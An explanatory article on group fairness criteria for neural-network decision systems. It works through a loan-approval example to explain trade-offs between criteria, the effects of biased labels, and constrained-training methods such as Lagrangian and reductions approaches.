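# Enforcing Group Fairness in Neural Networks, and Whether the Guarantees Hold on New Data

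## What group fairness means and what a guarantee promises

Group fairness is a family of statistical conditions for models that make decisions about people. Each condition compares a rate, such as the share of applicants who get a loan, between groups defined by a protected attribute such as sex, race or age. Lenders, hospitals and public agencies use neural networks to score people, and a network trained only for accuracy will usually make mistakes at different rates in different groups. Engineers can reduce this difference during training or by correcting the network's decisions afterwards, and sometimes they can prove that it stays below a limit. The value of such a proof depends on which rate it concerns and which people it covers.

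### From a score to a decision

A network for loan applications takes in what the lender knows about an applicant, x, and puts out a score s(x) between 0 and 1, higher for people who look likelier to repay. The lender picks a threshold t and approves everyone above it:

D = 1 (approve) if s(x) > t, and D = 0 (reject) otherwise.

A higher threshold keeps out more people who would default, and also more people who would repay. Hardt, Price and Srebro point out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) that deleting the protected attribute from x does little to even out the groups, because other features carry the same information. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues measured how much of this information the other features carry. On Adult, a standard dataset of US census records, a simple classifier without access to the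 sex column could still identify the woman in about 93% of random pairs of a woman and a man.

Suppose a lender has records on 10,000 applicants and knows whether each would repay, including those it rejected. (No real lender knows this, which causes problems discussed below.) Group A has 8,000 applicants and group B has 2,000. The base rate, meaning the share of a group whose true outcome is positive, is 0.50 in A and 0.30 in B.

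| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 4,000 of 8,000 | 600 of 2,000 |
| Repayers the model approves | 3,200 | 420 |
| Non-repayers the model approves | 800 | 140 |
| Approval rate | 4,000 / 8,000 = 0.50 | 560 / 2,000 = 0.28 |
| True positive rate (approvals among repayers) | 3,200 / 4,000 = 0.80 | 420 / 600 = 0.70 |
| False positive rate (approvals among non-repayers) | 800 / 4,000 = 0.20 | 140 / 1,400 = 0.10 |
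| Precision (repayers among approvals) | 3,200 / 4,000 = 0.80 | 420 / 560 = 0.75 |

The model is right about 6,400 people in A (3,200 approvals and 3,200 rejections) and 1,680 in B (420 and 1,260), so its accuracy is 8,080 / 10,000, or 80.8%. It is more accurate on group B, at 84% against 80%, because most people in B would not repay and the model rejects most of B. An applicant from B who would repay still has a worse chance of a loan than one from A, so accuracy by group is a poor guide to fairness.

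### The criteria

Write Y = 1 for a person who would repay and G for the group. The demographic parity gap compares approval rates and ignores Y altogether:

|P(D = 1 | G = A) − P(D = 1 | G = B)| = |0.50 − 0.28| = 0.22.

Some authors use the ratio instead, after an "80% rule" from the US legal literature. Here the ratio is 0.56, well below 0.8. Demographic parity has the practical advantage that a lender can compute it without knowing who would repay. Hardt and colleagues still consider it a bad criterion, for two reasons. First, a lender could satisfy it by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval percentages match. Second, it rules out a perfect model whenever base rates differ. A lender who approved exactly the people who would repay would approve 50% of A and 30% of B. Raising B's approvals to 50% would mean making 1,000 loans to a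 group with 600 repayers, so at least 400 would default.

They proposed two alternatives that condition on the outcome. The equal opportunity gap is the difference in true positive rate alone:

|P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) − P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)| = |0.80 − 0.70| = 0.10.

In words, the model turns away 20% of the people in A who would repay and 30% of those in B. The equalized odds gap takes in the people who would default as well. It is the larger of the differences in true positive rate and in false positive rate:

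max over y = 0, 1 of |P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) − P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B)| = max(0.10, 0.10) = 0.10.

Both differences favor A in this example. Applicants from A get loans more often than applicants from B who would have had the same outcome.

Equal precision turns the conditioning around and looks at the people who got loans:

|P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) − P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)| = |0.80 − 0.75| = 0.05.

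When this gap is zero, approved applicants default at the same rate in both groups. Equal precision is part of a condition that statisticians call sufficiency, which also requires that rejected applicants would have repaid at the same rate in both groups. Here, those rates are 20% in A (800 of 4,000) and 12.5% in B (180 of 1,440).

Most designers set a tolerance, written ε, and accept any gap up to that size instead of requiring exact equality. Cruz and Hardt do this for equalized odds in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023). With more than two groups, the same limit applies to every pair. A lender with ε = 0.05 would narrowly pass on precision here and fail on the other three measures.

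### Why no model meets them all

Closing one gap can leave others open or widen them. If the model has the same error rates in group B as in group A, it approves 80% of B's repayers (480 people) and 20% of its non-repayers (280 people), and the equalized odds gap is zero. But the approval rate in B is 760 / 2,000 = 0.38, which leaves a demographic parity gap of 0.12. B's precision also falls to 480 / 760, or about 0.63, against 0.80 in A, which more than triples the precision gap.

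No cleverer network would avoid this. When two groups share the same true and false positive rates, their approval rates differ by

(true positive rate − false positive rate) × (difference in base rates) = (0.80 − 0.20) × (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.12.

That product is zero only if the base rates are equal or the model is useless because it approves repayers and non-repayers equally often.

For precision the link is an identity that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived from the same four counts. With p for the base rate,

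false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × true positive rate.

If B has the same precision and true positive rate as A, both 0.80, then B's base rate of 0.30 gives it a false positive rate of 0.086, compared with 0.20 in A. Two groups with different base rates can match on precision and one error rate, but they must then differ on the other error rate, unless the model makes no false positives or approves no repayers.

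The identity resolved a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, which makes the tool, answered that a high-risk flag was equally precise for both groups. In the data, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and with base rates that far apart, both claims could be true. Chouldechova also calculated that to keep precision at the white defendants' level and lower the false positive rate for black defendants to the white rate, the tool would have to miss about 70% of the black defendants who reoffended.

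*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a version of this result for the scores themselves, before any threshold is applied. It requires that a score of, say, 0.7 means a 70% chance of the outcome in each group, that people with a positive outcome get the same average score in each group, and that people with a negative outcome do too. All three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Even if they only have to hold within a tiny tolerance, the data must be close to one of those two cases. A moderate tolerance allows more flexibility. When Chouldechova let the precision of COMPAS differ by 0.05 between the groups, quite a large range of error rates became possible.

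How much the conflict between fairness criteria matters depends on how far base rates differ between groups. Ceccon and colleagues list these rates for several standard datasets. In Adult, 31% of men and 11% of women earn more than $50,000. In a collection of chest X-rays, 41% of men's images and 40% of women's show disease, so the conflict nearly disappears. Where it remains, somebody has to choose a criterion, and the choice can't be made mathematically. A claim that a model is fair is therefore incomplete unless its author specifies which gap between groups it refers to.

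### Three promises

Engineers can intervene at three stages. Before training, they can alter the data, for instance by giving some records more weight. During training, they can penalize the gap between groups or minimize error subject to a limit on that gap (constrained training). After training, they can leave the network as it is and change its decisions, most simply by setting a separate threshold for each group (post-processing).

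Whichever they choose, they get a model and a claim that some gap is at most ε. Here Δ(S) is the gap on the training sample S, and Δ(P) is the gap in the population P that the sample came from. The claim can mean three different things.

The weakest promise is Δ(S) ≤ ε. It covers only the people in the lender's records. Anyone with those records can check it by counting, as in the table above, without assuming anything about how these people came to be in them. Constrained training aims to meet this promise but may not manage even that. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues, 2025) sets out constraints for neural networks that limit the difference in average training loss between groups. Loss is a smooth substitute for the error rates, and a small difference in loss doesn't ensure a small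 difference in error rates.

A lender cares more about the people who will apply next month. The promise for them is statistical:

Pr[Δ(P) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability here is over the draw of the sample. If δ is 0.05, the procedure behind the claim gives a wrong answer for at most one sample in twenty; δ is not the share of applicants whom the model may treat unfairly. The usual assumption is that the records are independent draws from the same population as future applicants. Records from a single branch, or from before a recession, would violate it. Much of the theory leaves out sampling error. Hardt and colleagues treat the joint distribution of decision, outcome and group as known, arguing that it consists of eight numbers, which a sample estimates well if groups and outcomes are reasonably balanced. The loan example is less balanced. Group B's true positive rate is estimated from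 600 of the 10,000 people, so its confidence interval is much wider than group A's. A network can also fit its training records too closely, so engineers prefer to check the gap on held-out data, which are examples from the same population that were not used to train or correct the model.

The strongest promise drops the idea that future applicants come from P:

Δ(Q) ≤ ε for every population Q within distance ρ of P.

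Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022) observe in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* that most fairness methods assume the deployment population is identical to the training population. They give the example of a diagnostic model that is fair in one hospital and unfair in a hospital that serves another community. The loan model can also become less fair by demographic parity without changing. If B's base rate fell from 0.30 to 0.20 while the error rates stayed the same, B's approval rate would drop to 0.22 and the demographic parity gap would grow from 0.22 to 0.28, but the equalized odds gap would not change. This promise therefore needs a value for ρ and a measure of distance that suits the fairness criterion. Choosing ρ takes a judgment about the future that training data can't supply. Because the lender knows P only through a sample, the promise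 usually also needs the sampling assumption and δ.

All three promises assume that the recorded group membership is correct. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) makes explicit that the standard correction for equalized odds needs the true protected attribute of every person in the data. Lenders often have to guess it. Suppose the guess puts 800 typical members of group A into group B, where 400 of them would repay and the model approves 320 of those 400. The recorded group B now has 1,000 repayers with 740 approvals, a true positive rate of 0.74. The measured equal opportunity gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.06, although the decision for every applicant is the same as before.

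### When the recorded outcome is wrong

The guarantees also assume that the recorded outcome is correct, and errors here can be worse. Every criterion above except demographic parity uses Y, but a lender has only a record of Y. Banks see repayment only from the people they lent to. Courts see arrests and convictions, which are not the same as offenses. Chouldechova cites FBI figures putting police clearance rates at 46% for violent crimes and 19.4% for property crimes.

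The damage depends on who gets the wrong label. Say the records show 120 of B's 600 repayers as non-repayers. If these 120 are a random fifth of the group's repayers, the remaining 480 are still typical. The model approves 336 of them, so the measured true positive rate is still 0.70. But the measured false positive rate is 224 / 1,520, about 0.15, instead of the true 0.10, because 84 good approvals now count as mistakes. Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, proved the general version for threshold rules. When a past decision-maker has overlooked qualified members of the disadvantaged group at random, a rule that satisfies demographic parity or equal true positive rates on the mislabeled data also satisfies it on the true outcomes, but the same does not hold for equal false positive rates or equalized odds.

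Random errors are the kind case. Suppose instead that the 120 all come from the repayers whom the model rejects, as could happen if an earlier lender turned down the same sort of people and wrote them off as bad risks. The measured true positive rate in B is then 420 / 480 = 0.875. Group B appears to do better than A, when in truth it does worse by 0.10. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the formula for data in which the labels of approved people are right and those of rejected people may not be:

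measured true positive rate = true positive rate × (true base rate / recorded base rate).

Here that is 0.70 × (0.30 / 0.24) = 0.875. The factor differs between groups, so the measured gap can be too large, too small or have the wrong sign. In the extreme case, a lender that records every rejected applicant as not repaying will measure a true positive rate of 1 in both groups, and therefore an equal opportunity gap of zero, whatever the model's decisions. A certificate (a proved upper bound on the gap) computed from such records could be mathematically correct but bound the wrong quantity.

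Experiments with deliberately corrupted labels support this. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) studied the task of outlining objects in pictures, and measured the gap as the difference between groups in how well the outlines overlapped the correct ones. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, as corruption rose from 50% to 75%, the gap measured against the corrupted labels fell from 11.4% to 10.0%. The gap against clean labels rose from 5.5% to 17.0%, so an engineer trying to reduce the measured gap could have been widening the real one.

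Biased labels can also make the model itself less fair. Ceccon and colleagues flipped 20% of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in the training data, then tested on unaltered data. On Adult, the gap in true positive rate between men and women rose from 0.08 to 0.21. For a neural network reading chest X-rays, the gap between groups rose from 0.01 to 0.09. It did not change on US employment data, which the researchers attribute to features that reveal little about a person's race. By contrast, removing 80% of the women from Adult's training data raised the gap only to 0.09. So collecting more data on the smaller group, a common recommendation for fixing unfairness, may do harm if the new records carry the same bias.

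Errors in the recorded outcomes can't be corrected directly without the true outcomes, but researchers can estimate how much error it would take to overturn a finding. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) derives limits on the true error rates using only the number of people whose positive outcomes went unrecorded, without assuming who they are. The paper applies these limits to COMPAS, supposing that enough white reoffenders escaped arrest to make the true reoffense rates of Black and white defendants equal. Under that assumption, the disparities grow for most ways of distributing the unarrested reoffenders.

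The same limits can be computed for the loan example. A lender who sees 480 repayers in group B, 336 of them approved, would report a true positive rate of 0.70. If another 120 repayers were wrongly recorded as non-repayers, the actual rate could be as low as 336 / 600 = 0.56, if the model rejected them all, or as high as 456 / 600 = 0.76, if it approved them all. If group A's records are correct, the equal opportunity gap is between 0.04 and 0.24.

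## Enforcing a fairness constraint during training

Constrained training aims at the weakest of the three promises, a gap of at most ε on the training sample. The designer writes the limit into the training problem itself:

minimize L(θ) subject to Δ(θ) ≤ ε.

Here θ stands for the network's weights, L(θ) for its average loss on the training records, and Δ(θ) for the fairness gap on those records. If the lender picks demographic parity and a tolerance of 0.05, training has to reduce the gap from 0.22 to 0.05 while losing as little accuracy as possible.

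### A limit or a penalty

An easier approach adds the gap to the loss with a fixed weight λ:

minimize L(θ) + λ Δ(θ).

Any standard training program can handle a fairness penalty weighted by λ, but λ has no meaning by itself. A lender who wants a gap of 0.05 can't tell in advance whether a λ of 0.1 or 1 will produce it, and has to train several times to find out. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026), which is mainly about output layers that impose fairness, describes a typical search, which uses cross-validation to pick the smallest λ that satisfies the constraint. The search gets harder with several goals. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, point out that penalty weights can interact in unexpected ways, whereas a requirement such as "a true positive rate of at least 80%" means the same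 thing regardless of the other requirements.

There is also a mathematical difference. Barthakur and Chamon (2025), in *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*, note that limits and penalties are equivalent for convex problems, where the functions are bowl-shaped and have no separate valleys. Neural networks don't give convex problems, and then some limits may correspond to no penalty at all. Suppose training could reach only three loan models:

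| Model | Error | Gap | Error + 0.09 × gap | Error + 0.11 × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.192 | 0.22 | 0.2118 | 0.2162 |
| Moderate | 0.212 | 0.05 | 0.2165 | 0.2175 |
| Strict | 0.214 | 0.00 | 0.2140 | 0.2140 |

Under a limit of 0.05, the moderate model is the best single choice, but no penalty gives it the lowest total. The original model has the lowest total for any λ below 0.1, and the strict model does for any λ above 0.1.

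### How the multiplier moves

The Lagrangian method keeps the limit and adjusts the penalty weight as training goes along. It works with the expression

L(θ) + λ (Δ(θ) − ε), with λ ≥ 0,

where λ now goes by the name of Lagrange multiplier. Each round has two steps. The weights take a step downhill on this expression, as in ordinary training. Then the multiplier takes a step uphill, in proportion to the violation:

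λ ← max(0, λ + η (Δ(θ) − ε)).

Let λ start at zero and let the step size η be 0.5. The loan model's gap of 0.22 exceeds the tolerance by 0.17, so the first update adds 0.085 to λ. From then on the gap adds to the training objective, and the weights shift to reduce it. With invented gaps after the first round, a run might look like this:

| Round | Gap | Gap − ε | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
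| 1 | 0.22 | 0.17 | +0.085 | 0.085 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.13 | +0.065 | 0.150 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.06 | +0.030 | 0.180 |
| 4 | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.005 | 0.175 |

The multiplier λ rises while the gap exceeds the tolerance ε and falls while the gap is below ε. It stops changing only if the gap equals ε, or if λ reaches zero and the constraint still holds. In well-behaved problems, its final value is the rate at which the loss falls as ε increases. With λ at 0.175, for example, raising ε from 0.05 to 0.06 would lower the loss by about 0.00175. Barthakur and Chamon show that this interpretation is only approximate for neural networks.

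With the three loan models above, the method never settles on one model. Assume that each round picks the model with the lowest total for the current λ. The method picks the original model until λ passes 0.1, which takes two updates. It then picks the strict model, whose gap is 0.05 below the tolerance, so λ drops by 0.025 a round until it is under 0.1 and the original model returns. In the long run, the method picks the original model in about 23% of rounds and the strict model in 77%. The average gap over all rounds is 0.05, the tolerance, because λ can stay bounded only if the violations cancel out on average. But if training stops on a round that picks the original model, the final model has a gap of 0.22. Cotter and colleagues plotted error and constraint violation through a training run on the COMPAS data and found oscillation of this kind.

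### Steps, surrogates and small batches

An approval rate depends on how many people score above a threshold. A tiny change in the weights shifts everyone's score slightly but usually moves nobody across the threshold, so the rate's gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent can't use it. Training therefore uses a surrogate, a smooth quantity that replaces the rate. For linear models, one choice is the covariance between the protected attribute and the score, which makes the problem convex. Barthakur and Chamon replace each yes-or-no decision with a sigmoid, σ(α(s − t)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 as the score s passes the threshold t, with α setting its steepness.

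A surrogate can greatly underestimate the gap in approval rates. Suppose half of group A scores 0.9, the other half scores 0.1, and everyone in group B scores 0.49. The average scores are almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.49, but with a threshold of 0.5 the lender approves half of A and nobody in B. A sigmoid with a steepness α of 10 gives a gap of 0.025, while the true gap is 0.50. A much steeper sigmoid would estimate the gap correctly, but it is nearly flat except close to the threshold, so the gradient disappears again.

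Training on small random batches of records causes a separate problem, because a batch estimates the average loss reasonably well but the gap between groups poorly. A batch of 64 loan records holds about 13 members of group B, so the estimate of B's approval rate has a standard error near 0.12, more than twice the tolerance. Equal opportunity uses only the records of people who repaid. A batch holds only about four of these from B, and roughly one batch in fifty has none.

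If the program takes the absolute value of the gap in each batch, this noise doesn't average out. A network that approved exactly half of each group would show an average gap of about 0.12 in batches of 64, and the multiplier would keep rising even though there was no violation. Writing the limit as two constraints, one for each direction, removes most of this bias. Larger batches also help. Drawing the same number of records from every group helps only slightly, since with 32 records from each group, the standard error of the approval gap falls from 0.14 to 0.12.

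### Fairness as weights on the examples

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) shows how to enforce a fairness constraint without changing the learning algorithm. The error and the signed difference in approval rates are both sums over applicants, so for a fixed multiplier the whole objective is too. Each applicant adds one penalty if approved and another if rejected. Any learning algorithm that accepts weighted examples can be used to minimize the total.

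Take a multiplier of 0.08, about where the first update above left it. Group B is 20% of the sample, so approving one of its members earns a discount of 0.08 / 0.2 = 0.4. Group A is 80%, so approving one of its members carries a surcharge of 0.08 / 0.8 = 0.1. Each wrong decision costs 1 as usual. The weight of an example is the difference between its two costs:

| Applicant | Cost of approving | Cost of rejecting | Training label | Weight |
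|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, would repay | 0.1 | 1 | approve | 0.9 |
| A, would not repay | 1.1 | 0 | reject | 1.1 |
| B, would repay | −0.4 | 1 | approve | 1.4 |
| B, would not repay | 0.6 | 0 | reject | 0.6 |

In group B, rejecting a repayer now counts more than twice as much as approving a defaulter. If the multiplier passes 0.2, approving a defaulter from B incurs a smaller penalty than rejecting one, and the label in the last row changes to "approve".

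The algorithm trains a classifier on the weighted data, measures the constraint violations, raises the multipliers for the violated constraints, and trains a new classifier. It stores every classifier, and for each decision the finished system picks one at random.

The three loan models illustrate why the solution is a randomized mixture. No multiplier makes the moderate model the single best choice. But a mixture that uses the original model for 23% of decisions and the strict one for 77% has a gap of 0.05 and an error of 0.209, which is lower than the moderate model's 0.212. Once mixtures are allowed, the problem is linear in their probabilities, and the multiplier and the mixture can reach an equilibrium that may not exist with single models. The drawback is that two identical applicants can get different decisions. Cotter and colleagues add that randomized systems take more memory, are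 harder to test and may seem less fair.

Agarwal and colleagues proved that the mixture's error is close to the lowest possible under the constraints. The mixture exceeds the constraint limit by at most (1 + 2ν) / C plus sampling error, where C is a cap on the multipliers and ν is how far the run stopped from equilibrium. With C at 100 and a small ν, the first term is about 0.01. The proof assumes that the learner finds the classifier with the lowest weighted error in every round. Gradient descent on a neural network doesn't guarantee this, and the paper's experiments used logistic regression and boosted decision trees.

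The method covers demographic parity and equalized odds but not equal precision, because precision is measured only over approved applicants, and the classifier determines who they are. It also compares each group's rate with the overall rate instead of with the other group's rate. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of data sheets for bias mitigation methods, warns that the difference between two groups can therefore be twice the bound that the user set. The difference can be that large when the groups are the same size. In the loan example, with its 80/20 split, a bound of 0.05 allows a gap of up to 0.0625, so a lender who wants a gap of at most 0.05 should set the bound to 0.04.

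On test data from four sources, including Adult and COMPAS, the method matched or beat the alternatives within statistical uncertainty. Most of the methods removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, although error rose noticeably on a Dutch census dataset. The researchers also tried a version without the lottery, which trains one classifier for each point on a grid of weights and keeps the best. Its test results were very close to the mixture's. The grid has one dimension for demographic parity with two groups. With four groups it has three, or six for equalized odds, and the researchers judged that searching those larger grids would take too much computation.

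### Surrogates for the weights only

Cotter and colleagues dealt with neural networks and step functions directly. They treated training as a game in which one player sets the weights to lower the objective and the other sets the multipliers to raise it. A related paper, *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (2018), explains that when both players use a surrogate, the result satisfies the surrogate constraint but may violate the real one. Only the weights need a gradient, because updating a multiplier requires only the size of the real constraint's violation, which a program can compute by counting decisions.

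So the method updates the weights using the surrogate and the multipliers using the true count. In the example where everyone in B scores 0.49, the sigmoid gap of 0.025 is below the tolerance, so using it would make λ fall. The counted gap of 0.50 instead raises λ by 0.225 in one update, and λ keeps rising, which puts more weight on the surrogate, until the counted gap is within the tolerance.

Since the two players no longer share one objective, the usual kind of equilibrium is too hard to compute. Cotter and colleagues proved that a weaker kind still gives a randomized mixture of networks that nearly satisfies the true constraints, again assuming that the weights player can almost perfectly minimize its objective. The mixture may contain every network from the training run, but a small linear program then reduces it to at most m + 1 networks, where m is the number of constraints.

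They tested several versions on seven datasets. On COMPAS, they used a small network and four groups (Black, white, male and female defendants). The rate at which the model flagged reoffenders in any group could be at most 0.05 above the overall rate. The excess in this table is how far the worst group exceeded that limit, and a negative number means every group stayed below it.

| Method | Test error | Excess in training | Excess on test data |
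|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.311 | 0.115 | 0.108 |
| Surrogate for both players, last network | 0.323 | 0.128 | 0.100 |
| Surrogate for both players, small mixture | 0.368 | 0.000 | 0.028 |
| Surrogate for weights only, small mixture | 0.317 | 0.000 | 0.011 |
| Surrogate for weights only, simpler updates, best single network | 0.310 | −0.007 | −0.009 |

When both players used surrogates, the last network violated the training constraint more than the unconstrained network did. The method with the best results has no theoretical guarantee. Across the seven datasets, counting the true violations fairly consistently gave better results on the training data, but Cotter and colleagues called the comparison on test data inconclusive. Because a constraint that holds on the training data may fail on new data, they advised practitioners to set tighter limits than they need, and in later work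 they gave the two players different datasets.

### FNNC

In *FNNC*, Padala and Gujar (2020) returned to the plain Lagrangian method. They compute the gap from the network's output probabilities instead of its decisions, and after every batch they update the weights by gradient descent and the multiplier by gradient ascent. They used batches of 500 or 1,000 records. A batch of 1,000 loan records would hold about 200 members of group B, and the standard error of B's approval rate would be about 0.03.

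Padala and Gujar also proved that the average batch gap on new data is close to the average in training, with a difference that shrinks as the number of batches grows. With a fixed dataset, larger batches give a more accurate estimate of the gap, but there are fewer of them, so the bound is weaker. The bound applies to gaps in average probability, so the example with everyone in B at 0.49 would pass with a gap of 0.01. They showed that their technique gives no bound for the ratio of approval rates, which the 80% rule uses, because two almost identical classifiers can have very different ratios.

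The paper's formulas for equalized odds wrongly divide the number of mistakes by everyone in the group. A false positive rate should divide by the people whose true outcome is negative, and a false negative rate by those whose true outcome is positive. For the loan model, the paper's false positive terms would be 800 / 8,000 = 0.10 and 140 / 2,000 = 0.07, a difference of 0.03, and its false negative terms would differ by 0.01. Under these formulas, a model with an actual equalized odds gap of 0.10 would meet a tolerance of 0.05.

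This makes the results hard to interpret. On Adult, Padala and Gujar report false positive rates of 0.123 for women and 0.113 for men, false negative rates of 0.080 and 0.081, and an accuracy of 85%. Given the dataset's base rates, these error rates would normally produce an accuracy of about 89%, so the figures can't all have their usual meaning.

### Adversarial training

In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) used a second network, the adversary, in place of an explicit constraint. They trained the adversary to predict a person's protected attribute from the predictor's output, and trained the predictor to get the outcome right while making the adversary fail. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true outcome, so it can succeed only by using differences in the predictor's output between groups among people with the same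 outcome.

The accuracy of the best possible adversary determines the demographic parity gap exactly. In the loan example, an adversary that guesses "A" for every approved applicant and "B" for every rejected one is correct for 50% of group A and 72% of group B, or 61% on average. That is 50% plus half the gap of 0.22, and no adversary that sees only the decisions can do better. Proving that every adversary stays near 50% would therefore prove that the gap is small.

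Adversarial training shows at most that one particular adversary failed to predict group membership from the score. Suppose half of group A score 0.1 and half score 0.9, while all of group B score 0.5. Because the group averages are equal, an adversary that uses logistic regression on the score learns nothing about group membership, but one that checks whether the score is near 0.5 identifies everyone's group. A lender that approves scores above 0.4 would approve half of A and all of B. Adversarial training therefore doesn't bound the gap between groups that a stronger adversary could detect.

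Adversarial training also has practical weaknesses. *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (2021) found that the adversarial methods of the time removed only part of the bias and that training was often unstable. It proposed training several adversaries at once and pushing them to rely on different features of the network's internal representation. This makes it less likely, though still possible, that they all miss the same pattern.

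### A benchmark on census data

The techniques behind these early methods are still in use. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes Lagrangian relaxations and surrogate penalties as the typical way to enforce group fairness in gradient-based training. The optimization algorithms used with them are mainly what has changed, and Kliachkin and colleagues compared several recent ones on the same task.

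The experiment used census records for 17,917 people in Oklahoma and a network with two hidden layers, trained to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The two groups were white people, 30.8% of whom earn more than that, and everyone else, of whom 20.7% do. The training set had 14,333 records and the test set about 1,790, and each algorithm ran ten times. The constraint applied to the groups' average losses, not their decision rates.

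SSL-ALM, a smoothed version of the augmented Lagrangian method, gave the best compromise. It adds two terms to the Lagrangian. One is the squared violation, so that a large violation draws a strong response even while the multiplier is small. The other pulls the weights toward a running average of their earlier values, which damps oscillation. The switching subgradient method has no multiplier: if the estimated violation is within a tolerance, it takes a step to reduce the loss, and otherwise it takes a step to reduce the violation. Stochastic Ghost solves a small optimization problem on several batches to choose the direction of each step. The test results were as follows, with lower numbers better throughout:

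| Method | Independence | Separation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.098 | 0.155 | 0.209 |
| Fixed penalty | 0.091 | 0.141 | 0.211 |
| SSL-ALM | 0.083 | 0.108 | 0.223 |
| Augmented Lagrangian without smoothing | 0.058 | 0.114 | 0.244 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 0.086 | 0.123 | 0.239 |
| Switching subgradient | 0.103 | 0.168 | 0.212 |

The independence measure averages each group's distance from the mean rate of positive predictions, so for two groups it is half the demographic parity gap. SSL-ALM cut that gap from about 0.20 to 0.17. Separation is half the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates, and that average fell from 0.31 to 0.22. These improvements are real, but the gaps are still far above a tolerance of 0.05. The rise in error from 0.209 to 0.223 is less certain, since the results varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.019 without the constraint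 and 0.013 with SSL-ALM.

The switching method met the training constraint better than any other method, but its test results on independence and separation were slightly worse than with no constraint. Two groups can have equal average losses but unequal approval rates. Suppose all repayers in one group score 0.6. Their average loss is 0.51, and a lender with a threshold of 0.5 approves all of them. If 73% of the repayers in another group score 0.9 and 27% score 0.2, their average loss is also 0.51, but the lender rejects 27% of them.

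In a second experiment, on Virginia data with five groups defined by marital status, Kliachkin and colleagues compared the constrained methods with a fixed penalty on the same differences in loss. The penalty did about as well once they had found a good weight for it, but its results depended heavily on that weight, and finding it took extra runs. The constrained methods, especially SSL-ALM, were less sensitive to their settings.

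The same group built a toolkit so that others could use these algorithms, and tested it on 46,144 Virginia records (Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues, 2025, *humancompatible.train*). This time they constrained decision rates, requiring each marital group's rate of positive predictions to be within 0.05 of the overall rate. Every batch contained equal numbers from each group, so the program could always compute all five constraints. SSL-ALM and the switching method both kept the constraints within bounds in one-minute runs on a laptop, and SSL-ALM reduced the loss faster.

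None of these methods has a proof of convergence for the general problem, in which the loss and constraints are non-convex, non-smooth and estimated from random batches. Kliachkin and colleagues found no algorithm with such a guarantee. Existing proofs cover easier problems. For example, the proof for SSL-ALM assumes linear constraints, but limits on a network's losses or decision rates are not linear.

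### Equality constraints and newer algorithms

Strict parity requires equal rates, and a tolerance loosens that requirement to make optimization easier. Barthakur and Chamon use the strict form, requiring each group's positive rate to equal the overall rate. Each requirement has one multiplier, λ, which can be positive or negative. The update is the same as before but without the floor at zero. λ increases if the group's rate is too high and decreases if it is too low.

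They tested this on ten random splits of COMPAS. The equality version produced the smallest differences between groups, about the same as a two-sided limit with a tolerance of 0.0001, while a tolerance of 0.01 left noticeably larger differences. The method can also set the positive rate to a chosen value. Requiring a rate of 0.5 in every group gave the same test accuracy as requiring parity alone, but extreme targets such as 0.1 or 0.9 produced models that gave nearly everyone the same prediction.

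Their theory bounds the difference between the lowest loss possible under the constraints in the population and the value that the training problem reaches on a sample. The difference shrinks with more data and with networks flexible enough to come close to the ideal solution, and it grows when small changes to the constraints have a large effect on the loss. The theory assumes that the constraints can still be satisfied after any small change in the required values, and that the functions in them are continuous. The second assumption excludes the true decision rates and leaves only surrogates such as the sigmoid. The theorem doesn't establish that the particular network at the end of training meets the constraints, although in the experiments it usually came close.

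In *Stochastic Penalty-Barrier Method for Constrained Machine Learning*, Bosák, Kliachkin and colleagues (2026) proposed an algorithm that multiplies λ by a factor instead of adding to it. Near the limit, the factor is 1 + violation / p, where p is a setting that the algorithm adjusts. With a violation of 0.17, the factor is 1.17 if p is 1 and 2.7 if p is 0.1. The algorithm then averages the result with the old λ to smooth out the noise. Because the algorithm applies a curved function to the violation in each batch, batch noise makes the result too large on average, for the same reason that it inflates an absolute gap. They proved that this error makes the constraint stricter and is at most the variance of the constraint divided by (2p × batch size). For the loan model with batches of 64, that limit is about 0.015 if p is 1 and 0.15 if p is 0.1. A small p therefore enforces the constraint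 quickly but may rule out good models that satisfy it.

In the paper's experiments, the method matched or outperformed SSL-ALM. For all the constrained methods, one pass through the data took at most 1.3 times as long as ordinary training with a penalty, and using 9,900 constraints instead of 90 made little difference to the time.

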